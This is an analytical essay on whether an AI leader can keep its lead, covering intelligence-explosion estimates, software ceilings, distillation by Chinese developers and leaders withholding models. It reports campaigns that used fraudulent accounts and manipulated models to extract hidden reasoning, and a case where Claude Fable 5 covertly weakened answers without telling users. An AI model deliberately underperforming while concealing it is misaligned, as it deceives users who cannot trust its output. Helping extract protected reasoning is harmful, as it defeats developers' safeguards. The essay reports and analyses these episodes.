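They considered image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

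Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because most of these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Past researchers also had a growing supply of chips, while a software explosion would happen without that growth, so they then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range consistent with either progress slowing down or an explosion.

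Forethought's follow-up forecast four months later, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gave a median of 1.2. It starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models. Further adjustments raise the figure to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. The factor of 2 is a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Forethought trusted the experiments more, and using their factor of 1.7 would have lowered the final estimate to about 1.0, which is the threshold.

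Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer and somewhat higher estimates of r, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realize. If chips matter as much as they do in Greenblatt's equation, r has to exceed about 1.8, and only the top of this range meets that threshold.

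Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That result depends heavily on how much faster progress gets when research labor doubles. Their averages imply that it becomes about 2.6 times as fast. Models of this kind usually assume less than a doubling, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Forethought's median, which also allows for the fixed supply of chips, is only about 1.2 times. With that figure and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years. So if r is above 1, progress would accelerate, but it could do so too slowly to matter much to a lead of a few months.

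A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter raises a more basic doubt about whether past gains came from research effort at all. The researcher's best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Some estimates of r assume only a threefold fall. Switching to tenfold would alone roughly double those estimates, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is 1.6. But at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't differ enough to account for that.

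Better data may explain part of the gap. Developers used to train models on raw web text. They now use carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. This does not clearly mean r will be lower in the future, because automated researchers might be able to make good training data without extra chips.

The other explanation is that some algorithms show most of their benefit only at large scale. One study compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the scale of recent large models gives a factor of more than 20,000. Researchers invented the transformer once, but its measured advantage kept growing as companies bought more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, that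 growth would stop. The extrapolation covers a 100,000-fold range, so the 20,000 figure is unreliable, but estimates of r probably count some gains from chips as gains from research.

If so, an explosion is less likely, but followers with few chips might not benefit. An algorithm that works best at large scale is worth more to the developer with the most computing power, even if everyone knows about it.

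The newsletter's author now considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year at about 15%. Better measurements might not settle the question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns over a limited stretch cannot prove whether growth will explode, because they could rise or fall later.

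### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought's forecast begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes a fixed supply of chips and is based on many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers.

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
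|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

"Progress" here means the combined gains from chips and software. Forethought assumes that each has supplied half, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years of software gains at the past rate. The field took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to ChatGPT.

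The 60% estimate depends less on compounding self-improvement than it might seem. Forethought assumes that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, as soon as the automated researchers start work. If it stayed eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, the company would make eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. Making ten years of progress in one year would usually require further acceleration. Forethought based the initial speedup partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times for overall progress.

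The first jump alone could matter a great deal for a developer six months ahead. At the median speed, the developer would make about two years' worth of progress before its follower had its own automated researchers.

Forethought also assumes a ceiling on how efficient software can become on a given stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and more research no longer helps. If r starts at the median of 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude up, the middle of Forethought's range, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, after a roughly 70-fold improvement. Progress then slows, though it may still be very fast. If r starts at 2.4, progress keeps accelerating until more than halfway to the ceiling.

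The steady decline in r is a guess. Forethought acknowledges that returns could collapse much earlier, or hold up until software is almost at the ceiling. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that regulation could slow progress long before software gets that far.

### Catching up near the ceiling

A follower can stay exactly as far behind in time and still close almost the whole capability gap once the leader approaches a ceiling. Suppose two developers have equally many chips, and each doubles its software efficiency every six months until it reaches level 1, where AI can do all the research. From there, efficiency doubles every month at first, but growth slows as it nears a ceiling of 1,000. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests the standard equation for growth that levels off:

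growth per month = k × S × (1 − S/1,000)

Here k is the fast growth rate that applies far below the ceiling. The leader reaches level 1 in month 0 and the follower reaches it in month 6.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 6 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 9 | 339 | 8 | 43 |
| 12 | 804 | 60 | 13 |
| 15 | 970 | 339 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 996 | 804 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 996 | 1.0 |

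The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's peaks at about 60 in month 6, just as the follower begins its own burst. The absolute gap between them keeps growing until around month 13, although the ratio is already falling by then. By month 24, the leader's six-month head start gives it almost no advantage.

A ceiling on software progress would let followers catch up in software, but it wouldn't close a gap in chips. If the leader had ten times as many chips, it could still run ten times as many copies of an equally good model in month 24, or train a larger one.

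Whether followers catch up also depends on the kind of ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, including the limits of intelligence itself, of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. Two developers stuck at the limit of neural networks would be equal only until one of them found a better approach. The leader would have had longer to look, but the follower might still find it first. If the limit is training data, a developer with data that nobody else has could plateau at a higher level than its rivals.

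### A limit, or a test that is too easy?

Followers can also seem to catch up because a benchmark has run out of hard questions. Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9% of a test's questions right and the follower's gets 99%. The scores look almost the same, but the follower's model makes ten times as many mistakes. On a job with 100 steps of similar difficulty, where any mistake ruins the result, the leader's model would succeed about 90% of the time and the follower's about 37%.

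METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete has a limit of this kind. Its tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current version to estimate anything longer. Two models that can both do all of these tasks might differ greatly on a month-long project.

When a follower matches the leader on a benchmark, a harder test can show whether software has reached a true limit or the benchmark has just become too easy to measure the gap between them. If software has reached a limit, the follower should also do about as well as the leader on new, more difficult questions. Otherwise, the gap should reappear.

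### Would the leader have used its lead by then?

The main reply is that the limit on AI capability may be so far above human level that the leader could use its lead long before reaching it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible.

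Forethought estimated how far AI could improve before reaching a ceiling. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations while learning over 30 years, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, with an uncertainty range of 100-fold to a million-fold. Human learning could itself be far more efficient. The brain has about 100,000 times more connections than the pieces of data it takes in over 30 years, whereas developers train language models on many more pieces of data than the models have adjustable numbers. Including this and other possible gains, Forethought puts the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first such AI.

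Much of that is guesswork, and Forethought notes that the gains would be far larger than any on record. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulations assume. But even the low end of the range, a millionfold improvement, is a thousand times higher than the ceiling in the example above.

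A higher ceiling makes the lead last longer, but a faster explosion makes it shorter. The next table shows for how long the leader's software would be at least ten times as efficient as the follower's if the follower reached level 1 six months after the leader.

| Doubling time at first | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 20 months |
| Three days | 6.5 months | 7.5 months |

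The advantage lasts roughly as long as the original lag plus the time the follower takes to get close to the ceiling. In a very fast explosion that climb takes only weeks, so a leader that starts six months ahead would keep its advantage for about seven months. The advantage would be enormous, close to a millionfold with the higher ceiling, but the leader would have to carry out all its plans in that time. If the follower were only two months behind, the leader would have about three and a half months.

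A faster explosion gives the leader a larger advantage for a shorter time. The leader does best if the ceiling is high and the explosion takes a year or more, but the longer explosion also gives a follower more time to learn from the leader's models and improve faster than it otherwise would have.

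## How much can followers gain by distillation?

Distillation can give a follower many of a leading model's skills within weeks, but only once outsiders can use that model. It can therefore limit how many months ahead a leader stays, but it does less to limit how much advantage those months give. Nobody has properly measured how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation.

### What a follower can copy

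In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces the term to a narrower 2015 technique, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Developers now usually train the student to predict text the teacher wrote.

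That text can include worked solutions, which show the student the steps as well as the answer. A record of the work of an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can show when to open a file, run a test or abandon an approach. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and developers can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often.

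A teacher model's worked reasoning seems especially valuable. For *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either the teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

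Distillation does not give the follower the system that produced the teacher. Even millions of good answers from the teacher don't contain the training code, the failed experiments or the reasons behind the design. If the leader has found an algorithm that halves the cost of training, a follower may pick up some of the resulting model's skills, but it will still pay full price to train its own next model unless it finds the algorithm too. The follower also needs its own chips to train the student and serve it to customers.

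### Why a copy trails its source

Followers cannot start copying a model until they can use it, and developers often have a model for months before the public does. The dates below come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), written the week Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the first event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff have Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | 0 |
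| Selected partners get it | April 7 | 42 |
| Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability | June 9 | 105 |
| Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | July 16 | 142 |

A follower that copied Fable 5 perfectly on its first day would still have been three and a half months behind Anthropic's own staff. For a follower that relies on copying:

shortest possible lag = time before release + time to copy

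If both times stay the same and followers can copy each new model well, the leader cannot get much further ahead in months, however fast it improves. But its capability lead can still grow if progress speeds up.

Copies are also incomplete. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to report. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

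A student can still surpass its teacher at some tasks. If the teacher gets 60% of a set of problems right, a developer that can check the answers can train the student on only the correct answers. The developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers. It can then use reinforcement learning, which may reward the student for passing a test instead of resembling the teacher. According to Lambert, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, first learned from examples and then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning.

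Distillation reduces the compute needed for those later rounds. When a model solves a type of problem only once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has very few successes to reinforce. If copied examples raise the success rate to one in ten, the model needs an average of 10 attempts per success instead of 1,000.

To pass the leader in every area, a follower would probably need to make its own discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable innovations have come from the developers with the most compute, and finds no reason to expect those with less to innovate faster.

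### The accusations of 2026

According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect training data. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

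| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

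On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, calling distillation the core of the strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI rather than a supplement to it. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. They also found that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before its launch, it had at most 37 days to do this, so the data probably went into the last stages of training.

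Anthropic has its own reason to stress distillation. It supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic answers that much of this progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said China takes protecting intellectual property very seriously. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

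The officials are right that the technique is standard. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has distilled OpenAI's models. Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese ones. The American objection is to collecting the data at scale, in secret and against the teacher model's terms of use.

Some Chinese researchers described their distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

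### How much of the progress does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a figure for distillation's contribution, and each either spoke for one side or had inside knowledge of it.

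Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models is a very efficient way to start a model on reasoning, but doesn't think it is the main source of Chinese progress or that losing it would hold Chinese developers back much. Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, discussed the question with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads a research team at Epoch AI. A big takeaway for Lambert from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

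The few attempts to find the effect of distillation in data are rough. scaling01 looked for a point at which Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could be the cause, but catching up may also be easier than leading, or the developers may have trained for the kinds of tasks in the index. The pattern does not appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and scaling01 had little confidence in the estimate.

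Hacking provides another test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so hacking skills should be harder to copy than ordinary coding skills. If Chinese models depended heavily on distillation, they should be further behind American models in hacking than in coding. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, but Z.AI reported coding scores close to those of the newer Opus 4.8.

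By October, Lambert (2026) judged in *Podcast #21* and other Interconnects episodes that the next version, GLM-5.3, had overcome that weakness and reached the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview famous in April. Either Z.AI built the skill largely without copying it, or the American safeguards let a good deal of copying through.

Anthropic's figures raise another doubt. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek. Yet scaling01's list of leading Chinese developers includes DeepSeek but not MiniMax. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and a few well-chosen questions may be more useful than many ordinary ones. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained.

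The best evidence would come from a developer that lost access to the models it was distilling. The Business Times reported in November that Z.AI had delayed its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which suggests that losing access slows a developer down. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that such losses will be temporary and will hurt independent developers more than big technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products.

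Arithmetic shows why the share matters. Lambert estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a follower five months behind has been improving as fast as the leader, then loses access to distillation and finds no substitute.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from distillation | Lag after one year without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months |
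| 25% | 8 months |
| 50% | 11 months |
| 75% | 14 months |

Ending distillation would extend the American lead to 12 months within a year, the low end of what Anthropic hopes for, only if distillation accounted for about 58% of the follower's progress. The official who called distillation the main reason may believe its share is that large. But the developers' published methods also include a lot of their own reinforcement learning, and the evidence better fits distillation being one factor among several. If so, ending it would probably add a few months to the American lead in the first year.

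Even that assumes followers have no substitute teacher, when they could use open-weight models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best of these are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, a point Lambert and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka discussed on Latent Space. A small student model may be unable to follow a much larger model's reasoning.

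### Making models harder to copy

Leaders can make distillation harder, but most of the ways to do so also impose a cost on honest customers.

OpenAI hides its models' exact reasoning from users and shows them a summary instead. In September, it reported that a campaign had been manipulating the models since early July to extract the hidden reasoning (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). It has since strengthened its defenses. O’Shei (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

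O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it. The first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears there, and without it, a customer may not notice until the agent has done damage.

**Limiting and closing accounts.** OpenAI closes thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Strict usage limits would also restrict ordinary users, because the campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as huge numbers of similar requests for one narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks for students, start-ups and security researchers, most of whom are presumably legitimate users.

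*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to change how a teacher model chooses its words so that its reasoning still leads to good answers but makes poor training material. In one test described in a talk on the paper, the teacher still got 80% of the problems right, while the accuracy of students trained on its output fell from 62% to about 45%. The altered reasoning mostly looked normal but contained oddities, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that people could find ways around the method.

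The American agencies similarly recommend that a company subtly alter its answers when it suspects distillation. If the company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Such mistakes are likely, because a company cannot easily tell from a request how someone plans to use the reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate, but distillation itself is not illegal. A contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that used a false name. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would publicly list those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April. Anthropic wants Congress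 to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal.

The same terms also bind the leader's competitors at home. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model because it could legally learn from a Chinese open-weight model but not from GPT or Claude. If Moonshot's models learned from American ones, some of the leaders' skills may have reached an American rival through a Chinese model.

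Chip controls could also limit distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* repeats Anthropic's point that large-scale distillation still takes substantial compute. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they are short of chips, since they can reuse one expensive answer from an American model many times. Tighter controls may therefore reduce how much followers can distill while making them want to do it more.

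### Does copying get easier as models do more research?

As AI takes over more research, a leading model's outputs should become more valuable to copy. A chatbot's answer to a history question teaches a follower little about building AI. A record of an agent choosing experiments, reading the results and fixing its mistakes could teach a student some of the research judgment that models still lack. (A follower can also simply put the model to work on its own research, which is a different route.)

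An agent's work is also harder to hide. A company can keep a model's private reasoning on its own computers, but customers can see every edit an agent makes to their files. OpenAI now scans the instructions its models send to outside software for leaked reasoning, though it cannot hide the instructions themselves.

The strongest protection against distillation would be not to sell the best model. Lambert observes that Anthropic and OpenAI now care most about uses such as automating their own research and serving their largest customers. OpenAI reported that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. Denain found this striking but warned that it might partly reflect how OpenAI measured the spending. A chip running a model for a company's own researchers cannot also serve customers, so the more the model speeds up research, the more reason the company has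 to keep it in-house.

If Anthropic had kept its model from the public for a year instead of three and a half months, a follower that relied on copying it would have been at least a year behind. But Anthropic would have given up a year of sales, which help to pay for its chips. The delay would also have achieved little if OpenAI or Google had sold an equally good model, because followers could have copied that one instead. A company can protect its lead by withholding its model only if it is well ahead of every other seller, or if they all withhold their models together.

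## Can followers automate their research with released models?

Followers already use AI models for part of their research, and anyone can rent or download models good enough to help. If a model could do all of the research, a follower with enough chips might trail the leader only by the length of time the leader keeps each new model to itself. The leader can try to prevent this by withholding or restricting its models, but it usually loses sales by doing so.

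### Skipping the steps in between

Parker Whitfill, who with Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, has questioned whether self-improvement would protect a leader at all. Suppose the leader's model 6 builds model 7, and model 7 builds model 8. A follower that can rent or download model 8 can use it to build model 9. The follower would have the best model in the world without paying to develop models 7 and 8.

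This is a different route from distillation, because the follower uses model 8 as a researcher and does not train on its outputs.

The argument assumes that the leader releases its best model, that customers can use it for AI research, and that the follower has enough compute. Renting slightly reduces the compute the follower needs, because the rented model runs on the leader's chips. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, 800 hours of work by Claude agents cost about $18,000. At that rate, 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person, would cost about $45,000. But the follower still needs its own chips for large experiments and for training model 9.

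A follower also has to manage without the leader's records. A model does not automatically know how its developer trained it, so model 8 might have to rediscover much of what the leader learned while building models 7 and 8. Today's models also cannot do all of the research themselves. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers. For now, a follower needs good researchers of its own, and the rented model only makes them faster.

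Even if all the assumptions hold, the follower should not expect to overtake the leader. The leader can use model 8 as soon as it is finished, but the follower has to wait for its release. The follower gets to model 9 first only if it works fast enough to make up for the wait. It might if it bought chips with the money it had saved, but the leader has also had income from selling models 7 and 8.

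### A three-month delay

Suppose the leader finishes a new model every six months, immediately starts using it to build the next one, and releases it three months after finishing it. A follower with as many chips also takes six months to build each model, always using the latest released model to do so.

| | Leader finishes | Leader releases | Follower finishes its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 8 | Month 0 | Month 3 | |
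| Model 9 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Model 10 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15 |

The follower is always three months behind, exactly the length of the release delay, so it finishes each model on the day the leader's version goes on sale.

Now suppose the follower has fewer chips and needs nine months per model. It finishes model 9 in month 12, six months after the leader. But it can start its next project with the leader's latest released model, skipping a generation when necessary, so it is never more than nine months behind when it finishes a model. If it had to rely on its own models after model 9, it would fall another three months behind with every generation and be 15 months behind by model 12.

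Released models can therefore stop a slower follower's lag from growing. They do less to limit the leader's advantage in capability, because a three-month delay covers more progress as progress speeds up. If both developers build equally fast and each generation is twice as efficient as the last, a three-month delay leaves the leader 1.4 times as efficient as the follower when a generation takes six months, and eight times as efficient when a generation takes one month.

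Released models help a follower less if they speed up its research but do not make up for the leader's accumulated know-how. For example, a follower that is 12 months behind might get each speed-up three and a half months after the leader, about as long as the public waited for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Its lag would then settle at a little over four months if AI makes research ten times as fast, or at eight and a half months if AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Without released models, the follower would get the speed-up only after building an equally good model itself, and would stay 12 months behind.

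### The cost of holding back

A leader could decide not to release model 8. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One researcher thought companies would keep the large model to themselves and use it to train cheaper ones for sale.

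Companies already use their models before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper that has since been updated, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as apparent examples. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a model, while Z.AI probably takes days. The American companies have been able to wait because demand for their existing models is so strong.

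Selling a weaker version brings in some revenue, but the leader can't weaken it too far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at release, against 58 for Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Few customers will pay a premium for a model that is no better than one they can download. As open-weight models improve, the leader has to release better models, which are also better researchers, to keep its customers.

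A leader could instead sell narrow models, or products that its best model makes. That might work well for drug designs or engineering services. It works badly for software, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so a model that is excellent at software will usually be useful for AI research too.

Capping each customer's usage would matter most if automated research takes a huge amount of computing power. But a large software company may use as much as a research lab, so a cap would restrict some of the leader's best customers. A determined follower could also spread its work over many accounts, as the distillers did.

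### Anthropic's attempt to block AI research

The leader can also sell its best model but forbid customers from using it to build competing ones. Anthropic's terms already had this rule, and in June 2026 the company also trained classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, to detect work on frontier AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists examples of this work, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models.

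At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The direct loss of revenue would have been tiny, but researchers and developers were furious, partly because a customer who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether it had been weakened on purpose. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that late the next evening, Anthropic announced it would openly pass these requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead.

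Anthropic said that making the restriction visible meant blocking more harmless requests, because a visible safeguard has to catch a wider range of requests to be robust (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*).

Experts told the South China Morning Post that the limits on Claude Fable 5 would make things harder for Chinese labs (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). The limits probably did, but only somewhat, because a follower could still use Opus 4.8 for the blocked requests and present many parts of its research as ordinary programming. The classifiers were also meant to allow most AI research.

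Anthropic cited safety, saying it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Whatever Anthropic's motive, Howard is right about the effect, because a compounding lead requires that the leader can use its best model for research while its followers cannot.

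Governments can restrict access more forcefully. Soon after the launch, the US government required a license for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for everyone. But the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would have slowed the leader's own research. By September, Fable 5.1 was available for general use.

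### A rival that releases sooner

A leader cannot decide alone how long followers wait for a model as good as its own. Suppose it keeps each model internal for a year, but a rival two months behind releases an equally good model after three months. Followers then get a model that good five months after the leader did. The leader has given up most of a year's sales and gained, at best, a few months over followers that would otherwise have rented its model.

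The less secretive company also gets the customers. It can spend their money on chips and learn from how they use its models. Interconnects points out that if self-improvement turns out to need user data, a developer that releases quickly could benefit a great deal, and its models would also stay competitive for longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete closely on price for the same customers. While Anthropic was dealing with the reaction to Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts. The plan may have had little to do with the restrictions, since OpenAI apparently expected Anthropic to cut its own prices.

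### Researchers anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken all of these defenses, because their developers can't take them back or see what people use them for. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can both do serious coding work. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

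| Test | Open-weight model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | GLM-5.3: 66.9 | Fable 5: 69.7; GPT-5.6 Sol: 72.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | Opus 5.5: 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 58.2% |

These scores come from the developers' own announcements, *GLM-5.3* and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and each company chose which tests to show. Fable 5's safeguards may also have sent some of its tasks to a weaker model. PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent tries to improve another model by training it further, is closer to actual AI research. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, and the best score in Z.AI's comparison was 41.8, but Z.AI had replaced the usual checks for one kind of cheating with a check by an AI agent.

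Some AI researchers prefer open-weight models. Interconnects describes regular reports from researchers who were still using GLM-5.2, the previous version, weeks after its release. They liked that it was fast and did not switch them to a weaker model when they worked on frontier AI systems. So a safeguard like Anthropic's may simply send researchers to a competitor.

However, a follower that downloads a model must supply the chips to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running that model on 64 or more AI chips. A follower that is short of chips has to divide them between running its automated researchers and testing their ideas, whereas a rented model runs on someone else's chips.

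Strong open-weight models could also become scarce. In May, Anthropic thought Chinese developers were moving away from open source by keeping their best models proprietary. The later releases of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro suggest this shift is at least not complete. But if those developers depend on American models for their research, a leader that stopped selling its models would also slow the development of open-weight models.

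### How much faster are the followers?

Anthropic says that Chinese labs use American models "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D", but gives no estimate of how much this helps. The followers' figures are mostly about their own models, and none measures the overall pace of progress.

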